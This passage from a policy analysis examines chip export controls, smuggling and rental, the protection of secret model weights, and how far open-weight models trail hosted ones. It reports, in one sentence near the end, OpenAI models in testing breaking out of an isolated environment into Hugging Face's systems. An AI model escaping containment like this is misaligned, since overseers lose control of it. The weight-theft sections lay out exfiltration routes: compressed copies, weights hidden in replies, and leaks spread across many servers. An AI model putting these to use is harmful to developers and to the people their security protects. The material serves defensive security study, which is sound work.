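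It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do all this. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It had also urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, which it would not have needed if it already had the power. Congress has not passed the act (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS now maintains that "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered data centres whose main user is a Chinese company. National Law Review treats this interpretation with some sarcasm.

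The new licence requirement applies only to chips that have left the United States, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent chips located there.

### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

There is no official count of the chips that Chinese developers use. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates the combined size of smuggling and rental. Tom's Hardware reports a figure from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, and Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* reports one from the news site The Information. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports one from Reuters.

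| Route | Estimate | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smuggling | 290,000 to 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Smuggling | More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware | SemiAnalysis |
| Smuggling, one network | At least 240,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, worth $7.5 billion | The Information |
| Smuggling and rental | Almost half of China's AI computing power | Grunewald |
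| Licensed sales | About 40,000 H200s in mainland China | Grunewald |
| Licensed sales, undelivered | About 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong | Reuters |

The larger smuggling figures are roughly compatible. Tom's Hardware converts SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, but it counts only the power drawn by the chips. A complete H100 server uses nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million chips, which is within Epoch's range. SemiAnalysis has not said whether its figure counts only the chips' power.

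Court cases give an idea of the methods. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and $510 million worth of them ended up with Alibaba in China. The defendants allegedly moved the servers' identification labels to substitutes, which they showed to auditors.

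It can be hard to tell smuggling from rental. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese games firm to one of Asia's largest chip buyers in three years, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. Grunewald cites reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025 and rented out computing power to Alibaba, among others. When Nvidia audited the company at the American government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

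A technical check on location might be harder to fool than an audit. Suppose each chip contains a secret key and has to sign a message from a server in Singapore. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the signed reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. But this only establishes where the chip is, so it wouldn't detect a company in Hangzhou using a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

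Rental is probably a very large business. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the company's total revenue would not suffer because it had a large backlog of orders. Both could be right if other customers buy the chips instead.

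Licensed sales have mattered much less. In July 2026 an American official called H200 exports to China "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia then sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October. In November it stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

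By then the main obstacle was China's own restrictions on H200 imports, which were meant to make the country less dependent on American technology. That is why the chips in the Reuters report were waiting in Hong Kong. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if the report is right, the United States has already allowed the export of these chips and only China is keeping them out of mainland data centres. But the figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The Information's estimate implies a price of about $31,000 per chip, or nearly $19 billion for 600,000. Either Nvidia has yet to record most of the sales or the figure is too high.

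The remaining route is for China to make its own chips. In early 2025 Transformer cited experts who said that Huawei was struggling to make enough chips and that none of the 50 leading AI clusters used Chinese ones. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026. The market has clearly changed, but open sales in China don't include smuggled chips or chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. If Grunewald is right that these make up almost half of the country's AI computing power, Chinese chips can't account for much more than half, and their actual share must be smaller because Nvidia also sold China many chips legally.

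### Whether the controls hold China back

Chinese developers behave as if the controls hurt them. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. An executive may exaggerate the harm from a rule he wants withdrawn. The effort that firms put into getting Nvidia chips is better evidence, because firms with enough good Chinese chips would hardly need to make it. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

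Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claims to have technical evidence too. He examined the published weights of recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group and concluded that all four developers had used Blackwell chips. Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers. Their pattern depends on the type of GPU that generates them, and traces of it survive training. If DePue is right, leading Chinese developers were still choosing American hardware in 2026. His method can't show where the chips were, so it can't distinguish smuggling from rental. It also seems to identify the chip that generated the starting numbers, which need not be the type used for most of the training.

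The same evidence counts against the controls, because it means the developers got the chips anyway. They presumably got fewer, later and at a higher price. Nobody has a good estimate of the resulting delay, and efficiency improvements keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given model.

The opposite view is that the controls help China's chip industry by giving it customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that shutting out American chipmakers could benefit their Chinese competitors. A Chinese firm that can't buy from Nvidia has a strong reason to buy Huawei's chips, put up with their faults and help fix them. The revenue then pays for Huawei's next generation of chips.

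When Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, the Chinese government kept most of the chips out to protect the move to domestic ones. This suggests that selling China more chips would not have stopped the substitution, at least by 2026. Beijing may well have become so determined only because the 2022 controls showed how easily Washington could cut off the supply. That is an argument against having started the controls, but it does not follow that ending them now would reverse the effect.

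The substitution argument also applies much better to the ban on chips than to the ban on chipmaking equipment. The chip ban increases demand for Chinese chips, while the equipment ban limits how many good chips Chinese factories can make, which is how Transformer explained Huawei's shortages. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers so far while strengthening their domestic suppliers. If China learns to make competitive chips without ASML's best machines, the controls will no longer slow its developers, but its suppliers will still be stronger.

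### Small groups with a downloaded model

Chip controls do very little to stop a small group from running an open-weight model, because someone else has already done the expensive training. For example, the eight H200s that can run K2-Horizon have a combined TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1 per cent of the limit in the November rule. Two of the chips could hold the compressed version. A server with all eight draws about as much power as an electric shower, so satellites will not detect it.

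The group can rent the server from a cloud company instead of owning it. The November rule would not affect the rental, because it concerns large amounts of computing for companies from restricted countries. It would not cover a lone graduate student or a terrorist cell in an unrestricted country. Fine-tuning a small model takes about as little hardware.

A government could in principle track every server of this size, but it would have to monitor a vast number of universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. Sastry and colleagues advise excluding such small amounts of computing from regulation, partly to protect privacy. They accept that controls on compute will be less effective for small deployments, especially once the weights are public. The controls would still affect a group that wanted to run thousands of copies at once.

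### How hardware meets the eight conditions

The scores below are for restrictions that aim to keep large Chinese developers from training leading models.

| Condition | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical bottleneck | Yes | Only ASML makes EUV machines |
| Few holders | Partly | Few firms make the chips, but many own them |
| Slow copying | Yes | Nobody can duplicate a chip without a chip factory |
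| Slow rediscovery | Partly | China makes its own chips, but has lacked the best machines |
| Separability | No | The same chips serve ordinary business and train leading models |
| Visible evasion | Partly | Large data centres are visible, but smuggling and rental often are not |
| Consent of holders | Partly | Nvidia lobbied for sales to China, then stopped them |
| Legal authority | Partly | Clear for exports of chips, doubtful for rental abroad |

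The November rule's exemption for recommendation software lets a data centre serve Chinese companies above the limit if they use the chips only to rank or suggest products and content. Nothing about the chips prevents these companies from training a language model on them, so BIS has to rely on reports of what customers are doing to tell permitted uses from restricted ones.

Hardware meets fewer of the conditions than fissile material does, so restricting it is more likely to delay China than to deny it anything for decades. Unlike plutonium, a chip can be used over the internet, which makes it just as useful to a customer in another country. However, chips are easier to restrict in one respect, because they fall behind newer ones within a few years, while plutonium remains usable in a bomb for decades. A Chinese developer that relies on smuggled chips therefore has to keep smuggling them,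 and each new shipment gives the authorities another chance to detect the smuggling.

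## Trained weights that developers keep secret

Chip controls do little to stop a small group that already has a capable model's weights. Preventing such a group from getting the weights is more practical, but it is possible only while the developer keeps them secret.

An unreleased weights file is the digital artifact most like a guarded material such as plutonium. It is expensive to make. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Few firms have a leading model of their own. The file is large, and a small piece of it is probably useless. RAND doubts that 1 per cent of a model's weights would need protecting, but warns that a quarter might provide dangerous capabilities if the model, like K2-Horizon, consists of many specialised parts. Developers can also keep all the copies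 on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can't do this with insights, which are also in people's heads and conversations.

The analogy with plutonium fails once a theft succeeds, because a thief can copy a weights file for any number of people but cannot multiply a stolen kilogram of plutonium. Nobody can recall those copies, so the weights are permanently public once one complete copy is on the public internet.

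### How long a theft takes

The least time a thief needs to move a file over a network is:

time = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ permitted outgoing data rate

K2-Horizon's public weights contain 379 billion parameters at two bytes each, for a total of 758 gigabytes. If a developer kept a file of that size secret, someone could copy it out over a one-gigabit-per-second office internet line, which carries 125 megabytes per second, in about 1 hour and 40 minutes.

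The thief may not need all 758 gigabytes. Models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to four bits, or half a byte, and RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would take only this smaller version. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also describes compression as helping thieves. The last three limits in the table are based on examples in RAND's report.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (758 GB) | Four-bit version (190 GB) |
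| --- | --- | --- |
| Office line, no cap | 1 hour 41 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 1 terabyte per day | 18 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 1 gigabyte per month for each of 50 researchers | 15 months | Under 4 months |
| 5 per cent of the full file per year | 20 years | 5 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 216 years | 54 years |

A cap on outgoing data works whatever method the thief uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it over the network. A slow transfer also gives the security team more time to notice the theft.

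Under RAND's example quota of one gigabyte a month per researcher, 50 researchers acting together, or an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts, could remove 600 gigabytes a year. That is 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model, but RAND suggests in the same passage that total output should stay below 1 per cent of the weights per year.

Strict caps also make it hard to sell access to the model. A cap of five per cent of 758 gigabytes per year allows about 104 megabytes per day. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that data centres hosting models often have to handle hundreds of gigabytes of traffic per day. A service that sent out 200 gigabytes a day would use up its daily allowance in about 45 seconds. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to accommodate,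 while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users.

Text usually compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could compress its model's answers and lower the cap without cutting customers off. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes that the most capable model give only very short answers to a weaker model, which would then write the full reply for the customer. This would allow a much lower cap on the stronger model, presumably with some loss of quality.

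### Insiders and compromised servers

A cap on network traffic does not stop an employee from copying all the weights onto a pocket-sized drive. An employee authorised to set up a copy in a new data centre may also be able to move the weights without exceeding any limit. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy, and that no more than 20 people be able to make one. For more sensitive models, it also recommends keeping phones, laptops and USB sticks away from the servers.

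The experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others said that limit was unnecessary or would make normal work impossible. Restricted software can ease this conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without reading its weights directly, but RAND notes that many common research tools need full access.

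An intruder who controls a server that answers customers can also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies, which the cap has to allow. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the replies by generating them again on a separate, trusted server. A model normally picks each word partly at random, but a computer can repeat the same random choices if it starts from the same number. The trusted server should therefore produce the same reply, apart from small differences caused by the hardware. Larger differences suggest tampering or a bug.

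On a 30-billion-parameter model, the method limited a careful thief to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model with a terabyte of traffic per day would therefore take more than 200 days instead of about one. That estimate is an extrapolation, because the largest model they tested is less than a tenth the size of K2-Horizon. The method also assumes that the intruder has not also taken over the checking server.

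Two hundred days may be long enough to make the theft pointless for a commercial rival, because better models will have come out by then. The delay matters less to someone who wants help with a weapon, because a model that can give that help today can still give it in seven months.

A thief may also attack many servers at once. Rinberg and colleagues imagine 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, and the theft could be over before anyone could react. A cap therefore has to cover all the servers together. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also suggests limiting how much data can move between machines inside the data centre, so that an intruder can't easily send the weights to a machine with an internet connection.

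### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, drew on interviews with about 30 security and AI experts. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | One of the measures it adds |
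| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A log of who accesses the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on all outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, except for serving customers |

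SL4 and SL5 differ in how much the attacking state wants the weights. Attackers at SL4 can carry out more than 100 operations a year. SL5 concerns the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize, for which they may develop tools aimed at a single company.

RAND stated in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop. Its experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 should include but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop everyone, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore a summary of expert opinion, and nobody has shown by experiment that a company at SL4 would keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

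They also assume that the state is foreign and working in secret. RAND warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services act against companies located there.

### Security in 2025 and 2026

Developers don't publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. The speaker acknowledged that no public statement supported this.

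The American developer Anthropic has given more detail than most. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. The company had also begun to cap outgoing data, with "preliminary" limits that it expected to lower over time until it would be very difficult to remove the weights undetected. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that the Level 3 standard as a whole had proved feasible and that it had been improving its safeguards since introducing them.

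This standard, AI Safety Level 3, is part of Anthropic's own scale and is different from RAND's SL3. It is meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and some insiders. It is not designed to stop states that specifically target the company or "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. These insiders are the employees best placed to steal the weights, though the approval rule makes theft harder for them.

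Leading developers can probably keep their weights from ordinary criminals, but there is no public evidence that any of them could withstand a determined attack by a major state. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of weight security as medium, which means it needs significant work before governments could rely on it to halt dangerous AI development.

### Known leaks

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on a public forum, and Meta never regained control of them. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. RAND was referring to these two incidents when it wrote that models among the most capable of their time had irreversibly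 leaked at least once, and arguably twice.

Meta and Mistral had already given copies to outsiders, so neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's servers. Meta let approved researchers take the file away, so its arrangement was not controlled access in the sense used here. Each researcher who took a copy then had to keep it secret too.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's secret weights in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that none took place. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such intruders often go undetected for years. A developer that discovered a theft might also prefer not to announce it.

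### Stolen weights and stolen access

Unlike someone who steals the weights, someone who uses a hosted model with a stolen customer password, or finds a request that gets past its safeguards, still depends on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor their requests, block the answers, close the account and repair the weakness for everyone at once.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can run it without external filters and fine-tune it to make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

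An intruder might also secretly run the model on the developer's machines. This could avoid the filters and monitoring until the developer found the intruder and shut off access. Distillation can also give a rival some of the model's capability without theft.

### Weights tied to particular hardware

If weights worked only on authorised chips, stealing the file would not be enough to run the model. The technique closest to practical use is confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip creates a secret key and never releases it. The weights stay encrypted outside this area, which decrypts them, runs only software the developer has approved, and releases only the model's answers.

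RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that developers should adopt confidential computing, but in mid-2024 they considered the version for AI chips not ready for regular use. The chips available then did not protect against physical tampering. A state is more likely than a criminal gang to have both access to the hardware and a laboratory equipped to tamper with it.

Confidential computing also can't help once a readable copy of the weights has leaked, because they will run on any suitable chip. Barnett and colleagues discuss a more ambitious idea, a model that can easily run only on specific hardware even if its weights leak. They rate its readiness as low, which in their scheme means that no working prototype exists. The restriction would also have to survive fine-tuning, since a thief with enough computing power could try to adapt the model to other chips.

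The restriction could instead be built into the chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with an international agreement on AI research, including chips that run only approved models, and notes that some of the 28 are not ready to use. Such chips would not run stolen weights that nobody had approved, but a thief could still run them on ordinary chips already in use.

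### Criminals and capable states

The scores below assume a hosted model whose developer has good commercial security, at about SL3. "States" means only the few countries with the most capable intelligence services.

| Condition | Criminals | States | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical bottleneck | No | No | One rented server can run a stolen copy |
| Few holders | Yes | Yes | Few firms have leading models, and they can limit access |
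| Slow copying | Partly | No | Caps slow a transfer, but states have more ways around them |
| Slow rediscovery | Yes | Partly | Criminals can't afford to train a leading model, but some states can |
| Separability | Yes | Yes | Most customers want answers, not the file |
| Visible evasion | Partly | No | Alarms may catch a large transfer, but states can stay hidden for years |
| Consent of holders | Yes | Partly | Developers want secrecy, but a state may bribe or threaten an employee |
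| Legal authority | Yes | No | Courts can punish criminals but have little power over foreign spies |

The clearest advantage of restricting weights rather than hardware is that a developer can sell a model's answers for years without giving anyone the weights. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep weights secret, so secrecy needs much less enforcement than an export licence requirement that a firm would rather avoid.

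Keeping weights secret can therefore deny criminals a leading model, which they can't build themselves, as long as nobody leaks it or releases an equivalent. A capable state can try to steal the weights while training its own model, so secrecy delays it only until one of these efforts succeeds. The delay may be long if the developer is well ahead and the state has more urgent uses for its best hackers, but nobody outside the intelligence services can estimate it confidently.

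The two groups are also connected, because a state that steals a file then has to guard it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the National Security Agency. A month later the WannaCry attack, which the American government blamed on North Korea, used one of the tools to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. If an intelligence agency stole a model's weights, criminals could get them from the agency without breaking into the developer's systems.

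## Trained weights that anyone can download

A criminal who can't steal a leading model can wait until someone publishes one that is nearly as good. Several companies, most of them Chinese, regularly publish the weights of their best models. Keeping one model's weights secret therefore keeps a capability from the public only until another developer publishes a model that has it.

### Why nobody can undo a release

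Anyone who downloads a weights file has an exact copy and can pass it on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the model-sharing website Hugging Face hosted more than two million AI models by 2025. A developer can delete its page there in minutes, but it can't delete the copies on other websites, company servers and home computers. A court could order people to destroy their copies, but only if they were in its country and it knew who they were.

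A downloaded model also runs without an internet connection. The download page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, includes instructions for running it locally, and free programs let people run smaller models on ordinary computers. The developer never sees these users' requests, so it can't block an answer or ban anyone.

Developers permanently give up these options when they publish a model's weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but users can remove this training by fine-tuning. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that model moderately resistant to publicly known tricks for getting past its refusals; this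 resistance does little to stop someone who can alter the weights.

Gomes objects that customers can weaken the safeguards of hosted models too, if the developer lets them fine-tune those models. But the developer can inspect the customer's training data, refuse the job or withdraw the altered model.

Licence terms don't solve the problem either, because a criminal can ignore them, though they may restrain a company that fears a lawsuit. Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

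### Stopping the next release

Z.ai could have kept GLM-5.3 private, but nobody can recall the model now that its weights are public. In August 2026 the company announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay publishing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security firms got access first, while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no plan to publish the weights of their best hacking models and require organisations to register to use them.

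Z.ai's two-week delay was short, but the company could have extended it indefinitely without anyone's help. Preventing a release takes far less enforcement than recalling a model, because only a few developers have a leading or near-leading model to publish.

Withholding weights restricts access to a capability only if nearly all developers of comparable models do it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many standard tests into one number, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 146.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5. All three came out between December 2025 and February 2026, and the uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between them. If only Moonshot had kept its model private, people who rely on downloads would have lost almost nothing.

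### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by an estimated three to eight months. The estimates vary partly because researchers define catching up differently. This lag is roughly how long secrecy keeps a new capability from people who can only use downloaded models.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. This test is generous to open-weight models because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.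 When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the lag grew to six months.

The average score gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, which is another reason to think four months is on the low side.

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, then compared it with other models by a method borrowed from the analysis of school exams:

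chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI gives each model a single ability score and each task a single difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit all the results. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of only about two months. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 most on tests that DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for. In an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. On a well-known set of mathematics problems, they scored 97 and 100 per cent.

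Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did better. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

AISI tested only hacking. It gave models 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack a simulated company network. The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the separate tasks, but on the network it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has fewer tests of that kind.

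Later estimates of the lag range from about three to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind hosted models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier leading scores, and on 3 December put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

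| Measured by | Date | Open-weight model | Lag | What the tests covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | General ability |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | General ability |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | General ability |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | Hacking |
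| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | Hacking |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Hacking |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | General ability |

The longer estimates are probably more accurate for general ability. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside companies hosting open-weight models sometimes run them badly, which makes the gap look larger. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

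It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. In AISI's hacking tests, it has narrowed from the six to ten months measured through most of 2025, but Epoch's average gap for general ability grew from three months over 2023–25 to four in early 2026. All these estimates run from the date a developer makes a hosted model available, so they leave out any time the model spent in private use before then.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

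UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July, before Moonshot's 27 July deadline for releasing the weights. They found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

In one test, AI models tried to write working attacks using 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, an attack that lets the attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

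In the other test, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest hosted models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to above 40 per cent. The two institutes still concluded from this success that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in.

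Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than the scores suggest. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately included a route through it, so a real company that watches its network would be harder to attack.

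A government that wanted to stop the release based on these results would have had at most four days, and the company was in Beijing.

### Whether restricting releases makes people safer

Gomes argues that restricting open weights may move the risk elsewhere without reducing it. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent, so most countries can't train a leading model. But they can download one and adapt it to their own languages and institutions. He expects that without this option they would depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to unofficial suppliers that nobody supervises.

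Countries that depend on another country's closed models can lose access to them. In June 2026 the American government told Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model this way. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), which recounts the episode, recommends open-weight models as one form of insurance for countries without a leading developer, but warns that they are more "politically exposed" than people assume.

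The evidence for a move to unsupervised use is weaker. Gomes cites chip smuggling, which concerns hardware, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Many of those tools are presumably hosted. He proposes instead to publish weights and build checks into the chips that run them, but ordinary chips already in use would still run any published model.

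Restrictions can also hurt defenders and researchers. AISI notes that some safety research, including its own, requires access to a model's weights. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of what the company thought was an isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business distributes open models, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more.

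Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, calls this overstated. He thinks developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all, because hospitals can't change their methods in a week as ransomware gangs can. Epoch researchers found support for his worry in October 2026. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive them, and according to Epoch AI's summary, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the best hosted models at the time.

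Most of this disagreement depends on which model someone proposes to release. A school system that wants a tutor in its own language doesn't need a model that can break into a company network, so restricting only the most dangerous models would preserve most of the benefits Gomes describes. Security teams would lose the most, since they need the same skills as attackers. They could get controlled access to a hosted model instead, but only if the developer and its government allowed it.

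Such a restriction relies on tests before release, which can miss what people will later get out of a model. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve the models' performance. A developer can still restrict a hosted model that turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested, which is a good reason to set a stricter limit for publication than for hosting.

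### Why developers publish, and when they might stop

A company that isn't in the lead can win customers by publishing a model, even though it gives away something expensive. A European bank that refuses to send its data to a server in Beijing may still be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. Some users will also pay the developer to host the model for them, as Moonshot's customers do. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, yet its stock market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Investors evidently care more about its prospects than its current sales, and popular free models help to show that those prospects are good.

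The Chinese government may have its own reasons to approve of open-weight releases. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) describes the American bet on leading models as one that may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

Developers tend to become less willing to publish weights once they have a better product to sell. Meta published Llama 2 in 2023 but offered Muse Spark, its new flagship in April 2026, only as a hosted model. Alibaba publishes many models but withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max. In August 2025 OpenAI published a model that scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, and two days later it released GPT-5, which scored 150, as a hosted model only. Z.ai or Moonshot might do the same if it took the lead, but whichever company was then behind would have the same reason to publish that Z.ai and Moonshot have now.

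Fear of a disaster could also change developers' minds about releasing weights, as it briefly did at Z.ai. China's draft licensing rules for large models could take the decision away from them.

The scores below compare recalling a published model with stopping the next release.

| Condition | Recall | Next release | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical bottleneck | No | No | One rented server can run the model |
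| Few holders | No | Yes | Anyone may have a copy of a published model, but few firms can train one |
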